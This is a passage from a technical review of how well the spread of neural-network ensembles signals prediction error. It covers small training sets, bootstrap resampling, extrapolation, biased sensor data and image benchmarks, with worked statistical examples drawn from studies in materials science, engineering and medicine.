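Accepting only the low-spread predictions gives no failures with ensemble A and one failure in ten with ensemble B. The correlation is the same for both because it depends on all 100 predictions, and B's extra failures at high spread offset those at low spread. Zeng and colleagues' correlation of 0.626 could likewise occur whether low spread reliably identifies safe predictions or some low-spread predictions have large errors.

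Publishing the failure rate at a few spread thresholds would settle which it is, if there were enough test cases. Even if the predictions for the 35 cell lines with the lowest spreads, out of 71, were all within tolerance, the true failure rate for such predictions could still be as high as 8%.

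## Small training sets

With few training examples, much of the input range has no nearby data, and the ensemble's spread there depends on how similarly its members fill the gaps. Suppose the training data for turbine gas temperature cover low and high power but nothing in between. Flexible networks may bridge the gap with different curves, giving a large spread. If strong weight decay or early stopping keeps the networks smooth, they may all draw nearly the same straight line across it. The spread is then close to zero, even if the true temperature in the middle is 25 °C above the line. In the extreme case, the networks learn almost nothing from the inputs and all predict roughly the average of the training targets.

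*Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports strong disagreement among five networks trained on only 272 molecules. Their typical errors varied with the random seed, and the standard deviation of those errors, 0.232, exceeded the target error. Accuracy also varied on a larger data set of 6,996 molecules, where one seed gave a typical error of 1.21 and the others averaged 0.53. Even with this disagreement, the stated uncertainty was too small. Across all the ensembles in the comparison, 90% intervals contained only 34% to 84% of the true values.

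### What identical training data leave out

The spread of a seed ensemble omits the effect of drawing a different training sample, and this omission matters more as the sample shrinks. Take members that fit a straight line by least squares, so that every seed gives the same line and the spread is zero. The line still depends on the noise in the training examples. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, fresh measurements at the same $n$ inputs would typically move the prediction at $x$ by

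$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

The standard error of a least-squares line fitted to nine evenly spaced examples with noise of 6 °C is 2.0 °C in the middle of the range and 3.7 °C at either end. An ensemble trained on the same examples with different seeds omits this error. With 900 examples the error is only 0.2 °C and 0.4 °C, so the omission hardly matters. Neural networks, unlike the line, vary with the seed, and Jain and Bates found that seeds contribute more uncertainty than the data sample does, but even their skin-lesion task had 900 training images.

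Bootstrap resampling restores much of the missing variation. For a simple model that predicts the average of its training targets, the variance between bootstrap members is, on average, $(n-1)/n$ of the variance between models trained on fresh data sets. With nine examples, the standard deviation would be about 1.9 °C if the correct value were 2.0 °C.

Giving each member a random 80% of the data, without repeats, restores much less of the spread. If each member receives a share $f$ of the examples, the variance between members is $(1-f)/f$ times the correct value. At 80%, the variance is a quarter of the correct value, so the spread is half as large as it should be. A share of 50% would make it correct. These figures are exact only for an average, but they show that the spread depends on the resampling scheme.

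The accuracy lost to resampling depends on how quickly the error falls with more data. A bootstrap sample of 100 examples contains about 63 distinct ones. The loss is harmless if the error levels off well before 63 examples. But if the error is still falling steeply at that point, each member will be clearly worse than a network trained on all 100, and the spread will partly reflect this extra error.

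Other settings also matter more when data is scarce. Bahl and colleagues found that the strength of the repulsion between members affected the uncertainty only when the ensemble was trained on less than about a tenth of their data set. With less than 30%, the average error also varied more between retrainings of the whole ensemble.

### A peak in the spread as the error falls

In *Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations*, Fonea, Peles and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training examples. They trained about 500 ensembles to predict the forces on sodium atoms, using simulations at 300 K and 2000 K. Each ensemble had 25 networks, and each network received a random 80% of the available examples. They divided the spread of the networks' predictions by the average predicted force to get a relative spread.

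The error dropped sharply between 50 and 100 training examples at 300 K, and between 200 and 400 at 2000 K. In both cases the relative spread jumped as the error began to fall, then declined once the error had levelled off. Fonea and colleagues suggest that some ensemble members reach the lower error before others.

A simple model shows what this would do to the spread. Suppose a share $p$ of the members already predicts correctly, while the rest all make the same error $G$. Then

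$$\text{ensemble error} = (1-p)\,G, \qquad \text{spread} = G\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

For an error $G$ of 20 °C and a large ensemble, the two develop as follows.

| Members that predict correctly | Error of the ensemble mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 °C | 0 °C |
| 20% | 16 °C | 8 °C |
| 50% | 10 °C | 10 °C |
| 80% | 4 °C | 8 °C |
| 100% | 0 °C | 0 °C |

In this model, a spread of 8 °C can accompany an error of 4 °C or of 16 °C.

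The sodium results follow the same general pattern. The spread jumped as the error started to fall, so it must have been lower with even fewer examples, when the error was highest. But a threshold would wrongly accept those early predictions only if their spread was also below that of a well-trained ensemble, and Fonea and colleagues do not make that comparison.

They also kept the number of epochs constant. At a fixed batch size, a network trained on 50 examples gets a twentieth as many weight updates as one trained on 1,000. Part of the high error may therefore come from too little training, and they acknowledge that training for more epochs would generally allow fewer examples.

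Fonea and colleagues call the peak a universal property of ensembles, but their explanation requires the members' errors to drop steeply and at different sample sizes. If the error falls gradually, there may be no peak. A single member can also create a peak. Two isolated peaks, at 595 and 685 examples, came from one network in 25 that had failed to converge.

Even with the full training sets of roughly 1,000 snapshots per temperature, the spread underestimated the errors on similar data. At 300 K, the mean absolute error for sodium was 0.005 eV/Å and the spread was 0.002 eV/Å. At 2000 K, the error was 0.011 eV/Å and the spread was 0.007 eV/Å.

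### Critical heat flux from nine measurements

In a study of critical heat flux, Furlong and colleagues trained three ensembles of 20 networks each, first on 7,350 measurements and then on nine, and tested them on the same set of roughly 900 measurements. One ensemble learned from the data alone. The other two were hybrids, in which the networks predict a correction to an estimate from the Biasi or Bowring formula. The table gives errors and spreads as percentages. The miscalibration area is zero for perfect calibration.

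| Training measurements | Ensemble | Mean error | Mean spread | Share of errors above 10% | Miscalibration area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,350 | Data only | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.068 |
| 7,350 | Biasi hybrid | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.077 |
| 7,350 | Bowring hybrid | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.082 |
| 9 | Data only | 35.4% | 23.5% | 70.8% | 0.113 |
| 9 | Biasi hybrid | 6.1% | 1.9% | 17.1% | 0.188 |
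| 9 | Bowring hybrid | 6.4% | 2.7% | 18.9% | 0.135 |

Furlong and colleagues consider all three ensembles well calibrated when training data are ample. When trained on nine measurements, the hybrids are far more accurate than the data-only ensemble, but their spread is much more misleading. For the Biasi hybrid, the smaller training set more than tripled the mean error and raised the share of errors above 10% from 0.7% to 17.1%, but raised the mean spread only from 1.3% to 1.9%. Someone with a 10% tolerance would have little reason to suspect from that spread that about one prediction in six exceeds the tolerance.

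The likely reason is that nine measurements are too few to learn much of a correction to the Biasi formula. The formula alone has a mean error of 6.9%, and the hybrid reduced this by less than one percentage point, so all 20 members share most of the formula's error. Including the formula made the predictions more accurate but also more similar across members.

The data-only ensemble's spread was a much clearer warning, with its mean rising about fifteenfold as the mean error rose about eighteenfold. Furlong and colleagues conclude that this ensemble was underconfident, because its calibration curve lies entirely above the ideal line, contrary to the usual expectation that scarce data make an ensemble overconfident.

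Their other figures cast doubt on this conclusion. If the errors were normally distributed and the spread were the right size, a mean spread of 23.5% would imply a mean error of about 19%, but the mean error was 35.4%. The comparison is rough because overestimates of small values produce very large percentage errors. The calibration curve, which Furlong and colleagues describe as the cumulative distribution of the errors divided by their standard deviations, can also be read another way. If the errors are signed, underconfidence would put the curve below the line on the left and above it on the right. A curve above the line throughout would mean that the errors are biased in one direction. The safer conclusion is that the data-only ensemble's spread was large when its predictions were poor, but it is uncertain whether the spread was large enough.

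A deep Gaussian process in the same study, trained using only the nine measurements and no formula, defaulted to an average and predicted nearly the same critical heat flux for every input. Its mean error was 63%, but its mean predicted uncertainty was only 10%.

Furlong and colleagues used only one set of nine measurements, so their experiment does not show how much the results would change with a different nine. They also chose the network's design using about 900 measurements kept for validation, which a builder with only nine measurements would not have.

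### Five labels against a shared bias

Data for a new task can also be scarce even when a model has seen plenty of related examples. In *Few-Shot Ensemble Learning for Catalysis and Application to Trimetallics for Oxygen Reduction*, Hill, Ruiz-Escudero and Montemore combined five published models trained on the same large collection of quantum calculations. They applied the models to 829 binding energies of OH, a molecular fragment, on alloys of two metals. These energies were calculated with different settings from the training data, which shifted most of the models' errors in the same direction.

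The ensemble's typical error was 0.505 eV. A version with four of the models had a typical error of 0.532 eV, about four times its average spread of 0.131 eV. Hill and colleagues then averaged each model's error over a few cases with known energies and shifted that model's predictions by that average. With five such cases, the typical error fell to 0.148 eV, while the average spread was 0.139 eV, almost the same as in the uncorrected four-model version. Similar spreads therefore accompanied both a large error and a small one, and the good calibration described earlier applies to the corrected ensemble.

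It is possible to work out why so few labels were enough. Let $\beta$ be the constant part of the ensemble's error and $v$ the standard deviation of the rest. Without correction, the expected squared error is $\beta^2+v^2$. An average over $n$ independent labels removes $\beta$ but adds its own sampling error, so the expected squared error becomes

$$v^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The errors scattered by about 0.14 eV around their trend, so $\beta$ is roughly 0.49 eV. The formula predicts a typical error of 0.20 eV after one label and 0.15 eV after five, close to the errors Hill and colleagues found.

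The correction helps only if $\beta^2$ is larger than $v^2/n$. On a second data set, with 85 energies for hydrogen on alloys, the models erred in different directions and the common shift was smaller. Correcting with one label increased the error on average, while correcting with five reduced it in about 95% of 1,000 random selections. After correction with a single label, every model also reproduces that label exactly, so the zero spread for that case is no evidence about similar cases. Hill and colleagues treat the spread as a practical indicator of disagreement, with no formal guarantee.

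### When selection uses up the test data

Builders with small data sets may also be tempted to use the same examples to select ensemble members and to test the ensemble. In *Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework*, Harispe, Gerard and Kler started with only 96 simulated cases of dripping, the regime in which they predict droplet diameter. They accepted a network into the ensemble only if its average error was at most 7% on both its validation and its test subset. With only about ten cases in each subset, a poor network could pass by luck. Because the test subsets had helped to select the members, Harispe and colleagues ran new simulations to test the ensemble.

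The original ensemble's diameter predictions were off by more than 10% in 38 of 171 new cases (22%). The test was hard because most cases came from regions with a high spread. Harispe and colleagues also ran simulations in those regions, which added about 140 dripping cases to the training data. The retrained ensemble was off by more than 10% in 11 of the 171 test cases, and the median error fell from 4.98% to 2.71%.

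The number of artificial inputs with a spread above 20% of the mean also fell, from 9,526 to 15 out of 1.2 million, though the most common spread stayed near 5%. High spread had therefore marked regions where more data would help.

Low spread was a less dependable guide. Harispe and colleagues next searched for device settings that would produce a given droplet size, with a penalty for high spread, and simulated the 30 designs that the search chose. Of these, 29 had an error below 10%. The exception had a predicted diameter of 189.8 µm and a simulated one of 227.5 µm, an error of 16.6% with a spread of only 3.1%. The prediction was too small in 22 of the 30 designs, which suggests a shared bias. (The paper at one point calls this overestimation, but its table shows that the simulated droplets were larger than predicted.)

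### Small test and calibration sets

One failure in 30 designs is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 15%, by the method in section 3. The 30 designs are also not fully independent, because they come in groups of three with the same target diameter. All three designs for 64.3 µm had errors between 5.6% and 7.2%.

Coverage is just as hard to measure with few cases. Suppose a builder has 20 test cases and 18 of the true values fall inside their 95% prediction intervals. The observed coverage is 90%. To find the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the true coverage, look for the value $p$ at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

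$$190\,p^{18}(1-p)^2+20\,p^{19}(1-p)+p^{20}=0.025.$$

If an ensemble's intervals contain 18 of 20 test values, the 95% confidence interval for their true coverage runs from 68.3% to 98.8%. The intervals may therefore be the right width, or they may miss almost a third of the true values. An ensemble with a true coverage of 95% would capture 18 or fewer of the 20 values in 26% of such tests, and one with a true coverage of 80% would capture 18 or more in 21% of them.

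With 180 successes out of 200, the confidence interval would run from 85.0% to 93.8%, which is narrow enough to conclude that the coverage is below 95%. Measuring a coverage of 95% to within two percentage points takes about 460 independent cases.

Very small tests can still reveal gross failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes the uncertainty bands of a ten-member ensemble as "severely overconfident" based on five held-out crash simulations. If five independent intervals all missed the true value, the 95% confidence interval for coverage would run from zero to 52%, which is enough to reject a stated coverage of 95%. But if all five contained the true value, coverage could still be as low as 48%.

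Builders who use a small calibration set to adjust the spread face the same problem. Suppose they multiply every spread by one constant, estimated from the errors in 20 cases. Even if the errors are normal and one constant is enough to correct the spread, the 95% confidence interval for that constant runs from 0.77 to 1.44 times their estimate. Intervals they label 95% could then cover anywhere from 83% to 99% of cases.

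## Inputs outside the training data

Even a large calibration set corrects the spread only for cases like those it contains. An out-of-distribution input is one for which the training data contain few or no similar examples, such as a reading from an engine running hotter than any in the records. Builders hope that the spread will warn them of such inputs. Training makes the ensemble members agree only where there are examples, so their predictions should diverge as the input moves away from the data.

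Nothing forces ensemble members to disagree on inputs outside the training data. They usually share an architecture, a training procedure and regularization such as weight decay. These shared choices can lead all the members to extrapolate in the same wrong direction, just as they can lead them all to fill a gap in the data with the same wrong curve.

### How networks extrapolate

Much depends on the activation function, the formula that each node applies to its input. One common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. A member with one input $x$ and one hidden layer of tanh nodes predicts

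$$\mu_m(x) = c_m + \sum_j w_{mj}\tanh(a_{mj}x + b_{mj}).$$

As $x$ grows, every tanh unit approaches −1 or 1, so each member's prediction approaches a constant. These constants may differ between members, but the spread stops growing. If the true value rises without limit, the error does too, while the spread stays nearly the same.

Another common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Far from the data, a ReLU network's predictions continue in a straight line. Suppose five such members all predict the gas temperature correctly at the last training example. Beyond it, their predictions rise by 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 °C per unit of distance $u$, while the true temperature rises by $2u + 0.1u^2$ °C. The spread grows with distance, but the error grows much faster. At a distance of 10, the spread is 0.7 °C and the error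 is 10 °C; at a distance of 20, they are 1.4 °C and 40 °C.

Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, tested ensembles on a pair of atoms whose energy depends only on the distance between them. They trained eight networks on ten examples, all at distances between 0.35 and 0.45 nm. Beyond 0.45 nm, tanh networks predicted energies that were too low, while ReLU networks predicted energies that were too high. Members of the same ensemble made similar errors.

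When Kahle and Zipoli assigned each node one of five activation functions at random, the members' predictions diverged much more beyond 0.45 nm. Below 0.35 nm, the predictions still shared a bias toward an energy curve that was too flat. A Bayesian neural network gave the sharpest rise in uncertainty outside the training data. Its computation is manageable with 64 hidden nodes but very demanding for larger networks.

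### Early tests on metals, water and molecules

In the same 2022 study, Kahle and Zipoli trained ensembles of eight networks to predict the forces on atoms in three realistic systems. For an aluminium surface, they trained on simulations at up to 1000 K and included tests at 1500 K. For liquid water and a benzene molecule, they trained on the lowest-energy configurations and tested on higher-energy ones. They then looked for a factor that would scale the spread to exceed the error.

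| System | Factor that covers 90% of errors | Factor that covers every error |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | 14 | 62 |
| Liquid water | 7.7 | None |
| Benzene molecule | 1.4 | 8.2 |

If the spread of an eight-member ensemble were the right size, multiplying it by about 2.1 would cover 90% of errors. By that standard, the spread was far too small for aluminium and water, and about right or slightly too large for benzene. No factor covers every error for water, because some predictions had a spread of zero and were still wrong.

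Ensemble spread also ranked errors poorly for aluminium. At 1500 K, predictions above a spread threshold had nearly the same error distribution as those below it, so picking cases to check at random would have worked about as well. For water and benzene, large errors were somewhat more likely when the spread was high.

The benzene ensemble used a different type of network, NequIP, so its better calibration could have come from either the network or the molecule. *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues, 2023) used NequIP for silicon and found the ensemble's spread unreliable, so the network alone is unlikely to explain the benzene result.

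Lu and colleagues trained a 30-member ensemble on liquid silicon at 2000 K and five densities, then tested it on eight crystal structures, on crystals with a missing or an extra atom, and on a surface. In the crystals, the error was up to about five times the spread, even though the many atomic arrangements in a liquid could reasonably be expected to cover much of what happens in solids. For the crystal with a missing atom, the spread changed by more than a factor of two between similar configurations, while the error stayed near 1 eV. Along some other series of configurations, the error rose as the spread fell, which multiplying the spread by a constant cannot correct.

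Lu and colleagues also found that an ensemble of four members had at most half the spread of the 30-member ensemble.

Their study contains unusually direct evidence of shared error. On 1,000 configurations of the liquid, the errors of any two members had an average correlation of 0.85. Write $B^2$ for the variance of the shared error across test cases and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the individual errors. If the two kinds of error are independent, the correlation is

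$$\rho = \frac{B^2}{B^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{B}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85}{0.15}} \approx 2.4.$$

The shared error was therefore typically 2.4 times the size of the individual errors, even on data similar to the training data. An error that was the same in every case would make the shared error larger, because correlation doesn't measure it. Training networks on different samples from the same simulations did not help; the correlation between their errors was 0.88.

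The silicon spread was still useful for flagging the solids, because it was much larger for them than for the liquid. A threshold at the highest spread seen in the liquid tests, about 2 meV per atom, would have sent all the solid cases for checking. Lu and colleagues object that this rule would also reject good predictions. Two crystal structures had similar spreads, but the ensemble predicted the energy of one accurately and made the other appear less stable than the first, when it is more stable.

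Their objection matters if the aim is to use the networks as widely as possible. In a safety-critical application, needless checks may be acceptable. But the rule works only if the spread stays above the threshold however far an input is from the training data.

### Carbon: when the spread stops growing

Kurniawan and colleagues tested that condition with carbon. Their data set contains 4,788 arrangements of atoms in diamond, graphite, and one or two layers of graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick). They took the true energies and forces from a quantum-mechanical calculation. They built four ensembles of 100 models each, by bootstrap resampling, dropout, random initialisation, and snapshots, and used the spread of the predictions without calibration.

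#### Familiar cases

All four ensembles were trained on a random 90% of the arrangements and were accurate on the other 10%, with typical energy errors of 6 to 9 meV per atom. The bootstrap ensemble had the strongest correlation between spread and error, but its spread was often too small, particularly for forces. The dropout ensemble's average spread matched or exceeded its average error.

Kurniawan and colleagues attribute the bootstrap's overconfidence to near-duplicates in the simulation data, the problem described in section 1. A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the $N$ training examples consist of $K$ independent situations, each recorded $r$ times with hardly any change, and the model predicts the average of its training targets. If the targets have variance $v$ between situations, then

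$$\text{true variance of the prediction} = \frac{v}{K}, \qquad \text{bootstrap variance} \approx \frac{v}{N} = \frac{v}{rK}.$$

If the training data contain $r$ near-copies of each situation, the ensemble's spread is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{r}$. With ten near-copies, it is about a third of the correct value. The probability that a bootstrap sample leaves out a given situation entirely is about $e^{-r}$. This is 37% when $r = 1$, but it falls to 0.005% when $r = 10$, so practically every ensemble member learns from every situation.

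The test is also easier because a random split puts neighbouring, nearly identical moments of a simulation in both the training and the test data. For most of the ensembles, Kurniawan and colleagues also used the test data to choose which point in training to take the weights from. Good results on this test are weak evidence that the ensembles would do as well on new simulations, even of the same materials.

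#### Diamond

The tests on unfamiliar cases covered two properties of a perfect crystal: its energy per atom when compressed or stretched by up to 10%, and the frequencies at which it vibrates.

Near the natural spacing of the atoms, the predicted energies for graphene and graphite were accurate, and the true values lay within one spread of the mean. As the crystals were compressed or stretched further, the error grew faster than the spread. The results for diamond were much worse. Most of the true energies were more than one spread from the mean, and the predicted energy levelled off as diamond was stretched, when it should have risen. The spread remained low, so a user would have had little reason to doubt the result.

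Yet the training data included 759 arrangements of diamond. To find out what went wrong, Kurniawan and colleagues examined the networks' inputs, which are numbers that describe each atom's surroundings. They projected these onto the two directions in which the training data vary most, which account for 98% of the variance. In this projection, the surroundings in the test crystals of diamond barely overlapped with the training data.

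This is probably because the diamond training examples came from simulations at 300 K or more, in which heat displaces the atoms irregularly, while the test crystals were perfectly regular and uniformly compressed or stretched. Only the data for single-layer graphene included deliberate stretching and compression, by up to 3%, and graphite consists of graphene layers. Checking only whether the training set included diamond would not have revealed the gap.

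The predicted vibration frequencies of diamond were also badly wrong. The ensemble spread was wide in several regions, but the true values often lay outside it. The spread again failed to measure the size of the error, though a wide spread would at least prompt a user to check.

#### Falling spread, growing error

The gap in the data explains the errors in the diamond energies but not the low spread. Kurniawan and colleagues extended the range for graphene and graphite to 20%. The spread rose modestly at first, more slowly than the error, then levelled off or even fell while the error kept growing. This pattern appeared in all four ensembles and all three materials. An ensemble of SchNet models, a more modern type of network, was also overconfident, and its spread sometimes levelled off too.

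A threshold on ensemble spread can fail when the spread rises just outside the training range and falls again farther out. Suppose the spread of a gas temperature prediction is 2 °C within the training range, 8 °C just outside it and 4 °C far outside it. A threshold of 5 °C flags the moderate extrapolations but accepts the extreme ones, where the errors are largest.

Kurniawan and colleagues considered whether the tanh nodes might explain the low spread, because their outputs stop responding to the input once they reach −1 or 1. In graphene compressed to a spacing of 2.0 Å, where the spread was low, the nodes' final outputs had reached these limits. They were more varied at 2.3 Å, where the spread was higher. But the outputs also reached the limits near the natural spacing, well within the training range, so this explanation is incomplete. It also explains a spread that levels off better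 than one that falls, since the members' predictions can settle at different constants. Kurniawan and colleagues leave the cause open.

Raising the dropout ratio to make the members more diverse helped only for stretched diamond. The spread there grew and the energy curve took on the right shape, though Kurniawan and colleagues consider the better shape accidental. For compressed diamond, neither the error nor the spread changed much. At a ratio of 80%, the network had lost most of its ability to learn and predicted an almost flat curve.

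A large spread among an ensemble's predictions can be a sign that the models are extrapolating, but it does not reliably indicate how far the input is from the training data. A low spread does not rule out extrapolation, because it can occur both within the training range and far outside it.

### Twelve tests with images

The studies of atoms all concern one field, in which the targets are calculated and have almost no noise. Gustafsson and colleagues ran a broader test on eight image data sets, four of them medical. Two of the eight are synthetic, and adding two more versions of each brought the total to twelve. In two of the twelve, the test images resemble the training images.

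Gustafsson and colleagues compared five common ways of producing 90% prediction intervals. Two used ensembles of five networks. The plain ensemble was trained on squared error, and its only measure of uncertainty was the spread of its members' predictions. The members of the Gaussian ensemble also predicted a variance. The third method was a single network that also predicted a variance. The fourth, quantile regression, predicts the ends of the interval directly. The fifth, conformal prediction, gives every case an interval of the same width, based on errors on held-out data. Before testing, the researchers adjusted all the intervals to contain exactly 90% of the true values in a validation set that resembled the training data.

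| Quantity predicted | How the test images differ | Coverage, plain ensemble | Coverage, Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | No difference | 90% | 90% |
| Number of cells | Many counts below or above the training range | 50% | 59% |
| Number of cells | Many counts in a gap in the training range | 68% | 71% |
| Angle of a chair | No difference | 91% | 91% |
| Angle of a chair | Many angles below or above the training range | 61% | 62% |
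| Angle of a chair | Many angles in a gap in the training range | 75% | 73% |
| Wealth, from satellite images | Different African countries | 87% | 87% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Hearts at their fullest instead of fully contracted | 71% | 80% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Different scans, chosen at random | 88% | 87% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Australian instead of Austrian images | 74% | 82% |
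| Area of cell nuclei | Different institutions | 81% | 55% |
| Area of buildings | Rural Austria instead of two US cities | 77% | 81% |

Both ensembles had the right coverage when the test images were like the training images, and coverage fell step by step as Gustafsson and colleagues increased the difference between them. For heart volume, the intervals from all five methods contained the true value for 60% to 80% of patients, instead of the intended 90%.

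Averages over a whole test set understate the problem for unfamiliar inputs. In the chair test with angles beyond the training range, the networks were trained on angles between 15° and 75° and tested on angles between 0° and 90°, so about a third of the test images were outside the training range. Coverage over the whole test set was 62%. If coverage remained at 90% for the familiar two thirds, intervals for the unfamiliar third contained the true angle only about one time in twenty.

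Adding a variance output usually helped or made little difference, but in the test with cell nuclei it lowered coverage to 55%, compared with 81% for the plain ensemble. Gustafsson and colleagues have no explanation for this. The noise estimate that worked so well for the wind turbine in section 4 may therefore not work as well at a new site.

Part of the loss of coverage may have occurred because Gustafsson and colleagues added the same amount to every interval instead of multiplying its width. Suppose a spread of 2 gives a 90% interval of ±3.3, but covering 90% of the validation data takes ±10. The adjustment then adds 6.7 on each side. If an unfamiliar input doubles the spread, the interval grows only to ±13.3, whereas multiplication would have given ±20. When the raw spread is much too small, intervals adjusted by addition barely change with the spread.

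The ensembles nevertheless did best among the five methods on the six data sets with real images. In an average of the published results, coverage missed the 90% target by about 10 percentage points for the plain ensemble, about 11 for the Gaussian one, and about 14 for each of the other three methods. The ensembles also ranked best overall for error size and interval width on validation data. These results are a good reason to choose an ensemble over the other three methods, but not to trust its intervals on unfamiliar images.

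### Rejecting the most uncertain images

Gustafsson and colleagues also tested whether rejecting uncertain cases restores the coverage. For the Gaussian ensemble, they computed the variance between the members' predicted means, which is the squared spread, and rejected images above a threshold set to accept 95% of the validation images. They compared this rule with one that ignores disagreement and instead rejects images whose features are too unusual compared with those of the training images. Features are the numbers a network computes from an image before making its prediction.

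| Test | Coverage, all images | Accepted by spread | Coverage of accepted images | Accepted by features | Coverage of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, counts beyond the range | 59% | 75% | 66% | 54% | 88% |
| Chairs, angles beyond the range | 62% | 77% | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Heart volume | 80% | 69% | 76% | 65% | 80% |
| Skin lesions | 82% | 78% | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| Cell nuclei | 55% | 95% | 56% | 88% | 55% |
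| Buildings | 81% | 57% | 84% | 69% | 85% |

In the first cell test, the networks were trained on images with counts from 51 to 150 and tested on images with counts from 1 to 200. If the counts are evenly distributed, half the test images are outside the training range. The spread rule rejected only a quarter of all images, so it accepted at least half of the out-of-range images. The feature rule rejected 46% of all images, close to the ideal 50%, and nearly restored the coverage.

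Neither rule helped much on real images. The most worrying case was predicting the area of cell nuclei, where the spread rule accepted 95% of the images, the same share as on validation data. The spread therefore did not indicate that the slides came from different institutions, even though nearly half the prediction intervals missed the true value.

The result for heart volume looks even stranger. Rejecting 31% of the images lowered the coverage from 80% to 76%. The coverage of the rejected images follows from these figures:

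$$\frac{0.796 - 0.686\times 0.763}{0.314} \approx 0.87.$$

The intervals contained the true value for about 87% of the rejected images, a higher share than for the accepted images. This is probably because a larger spread widens the interval, and wider intervals miss less often. The rule rejected images whose intervals were wide enough to cover large errors and kept those with narrower intervals.

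Gustafsson and colleagues show that rejecting images with a high spread cannot be relied on to make the remaining intervals trustworthy. This does not prove that the accepted predictions had larger errors in millilitres, because whether an interval contains the true value depends on its width as well as the size of the error. An accepted prediction with a narrow interval can miss the true value and still be within the tolerance, even when a rejected one with a wide interval has a larger error and covers it. The paper does not report the errors of the accepted predictions, so its results do not give the failure rate for a fixed tolerance.

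### Work since the image benchmark

The more recent carbon study repeats the benchmark's main finding in another field, with good results on familiar cases and overconfidence outside them. Its review of atomic-model comparisons published between 2022 and 2026 also found no clear winner. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude from these studies that how well an uncertainty method performs depends on the data, the measure, the model's configuration and the intended use.

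How far the test cases lie from the training data probably explains some of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues note that some earlier comparisons found errors roughly proportional to the uncertainty, which would make correction easy. They add that the unfamiliar cases in those comparisons were much closer to the training data than silicon crystals are to the liquid.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares methods on engineering data at several degrees of difference between training and test data. The methods include an ensemble of five networks with variance outputs. The paper reports coverage for the worst group of cases as well as the average. It also measures interval width, because a method could achieve perfect coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. Accuracy and coverage change together as the data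 shift, but they rank the methods differently, so the method with the smallest errors may not have the best coverage under shift.

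## Biased training data and rare extremes

An ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer for a familiar input if its training data are wrong or incomplete. A network trained on squared error learns the average recorded target among the training cases with a given input. The user needs the average true value among all cases with that input, including those missing from the data. If $y_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded value, the gap between the two averages is

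$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[y_{\text{rec}} \mid x,\ \text{case in the data}].$$

Every ensemble member has this same gap, so it adds to their shared error but not to the spread of their predictions. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the gap.

Systematic measurement error creates the gap by making $y_{\text{rec}}$ differ from $y$, and selective sampling creates it by changing which cases enter the second average. Rare extremes can cause shared error even when the records are correct and complete, because there may be too few of them to stop the ensemble members from learning the smooth function that fits the ordinary cases.

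### A sensor that reads 5% low

Suppose the gas temperature sensors in a fleet of engines are accurate up to 600 °C and read 5% low above that. At a true temperature of 640 °C, they record 608 °C. Five members trained on these readings might predict 605, 611, 608, 604 and 612 °C. Their spread is 3.54 °C, the same as in section 1, but their mean of 608 °C is 32 °C too low. If the engine's limit is 630 °C, the ensemble predicts a temperature 22 °C below the limit when the true temperature is 10 °C above it.

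A test set from the same sensors would not reveal the fault. Assume that near this temperature the readings are normally distributed around the predictions with a standard deviation of 3.9 °C, which gives a five-member ensemble an error-to-spread ratio of 1. The tolerance is 10 °C.

| Check near 640 °C | Against the same sensors | Against an independent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0 °C | 32 °C |
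| Typical error | 3.9 °C | 32.2 °C |
| Error-to-spread ratio | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% | Practically 0% |
| Predictions outside the tolerance | 1% | Practically 100% |

Bootstrap resampling would not help, because every resample contains the same low readings. A variance output would not help either, because the fault has lowered the targets and the predictions by the same amount, leaving no trace in the training residuals. In the one-dimensional example from section 2, the variance output absorbed some of the systematic error because that error appeared in the residuals.

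The variance output does respond if only half the engines have the faulty sensor and the inputs do not show which half. The readings at this operating point are then around either 608 or 640 °C, the members predict 624 °C, and the variance output learns a standard deviation of at least 16 °C. The spread of the members' predictions stays small because they all learn the same average.

An independent reference, such as a separately calibrated probe, exposes the fault quickly. With a scatter of 3.9 °C, the average of five comparisons has a standard error of 1.7 °C, which is small enough to detect a shift of 32 °C. Showing that accepted predictions rarely fail takes hundreds of cases (section 3). The five readings must come from above 600 °C, because the sensor is accurate at 550 °C and no number of comparisons there would reveal the fault.

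#### Faulty labels in X-rays

People and labelling rules can introduce the same kind of error. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) studied medical image classification, where networks choose a category, unlike in regression. For chest X-rays, they trained 50 networks with each of four architectures, varying only the starting weights of the last layer within each architecture. Their ensembles gave a diagnosis only if all members agreed, yet some X-rays were misclassified by every member.

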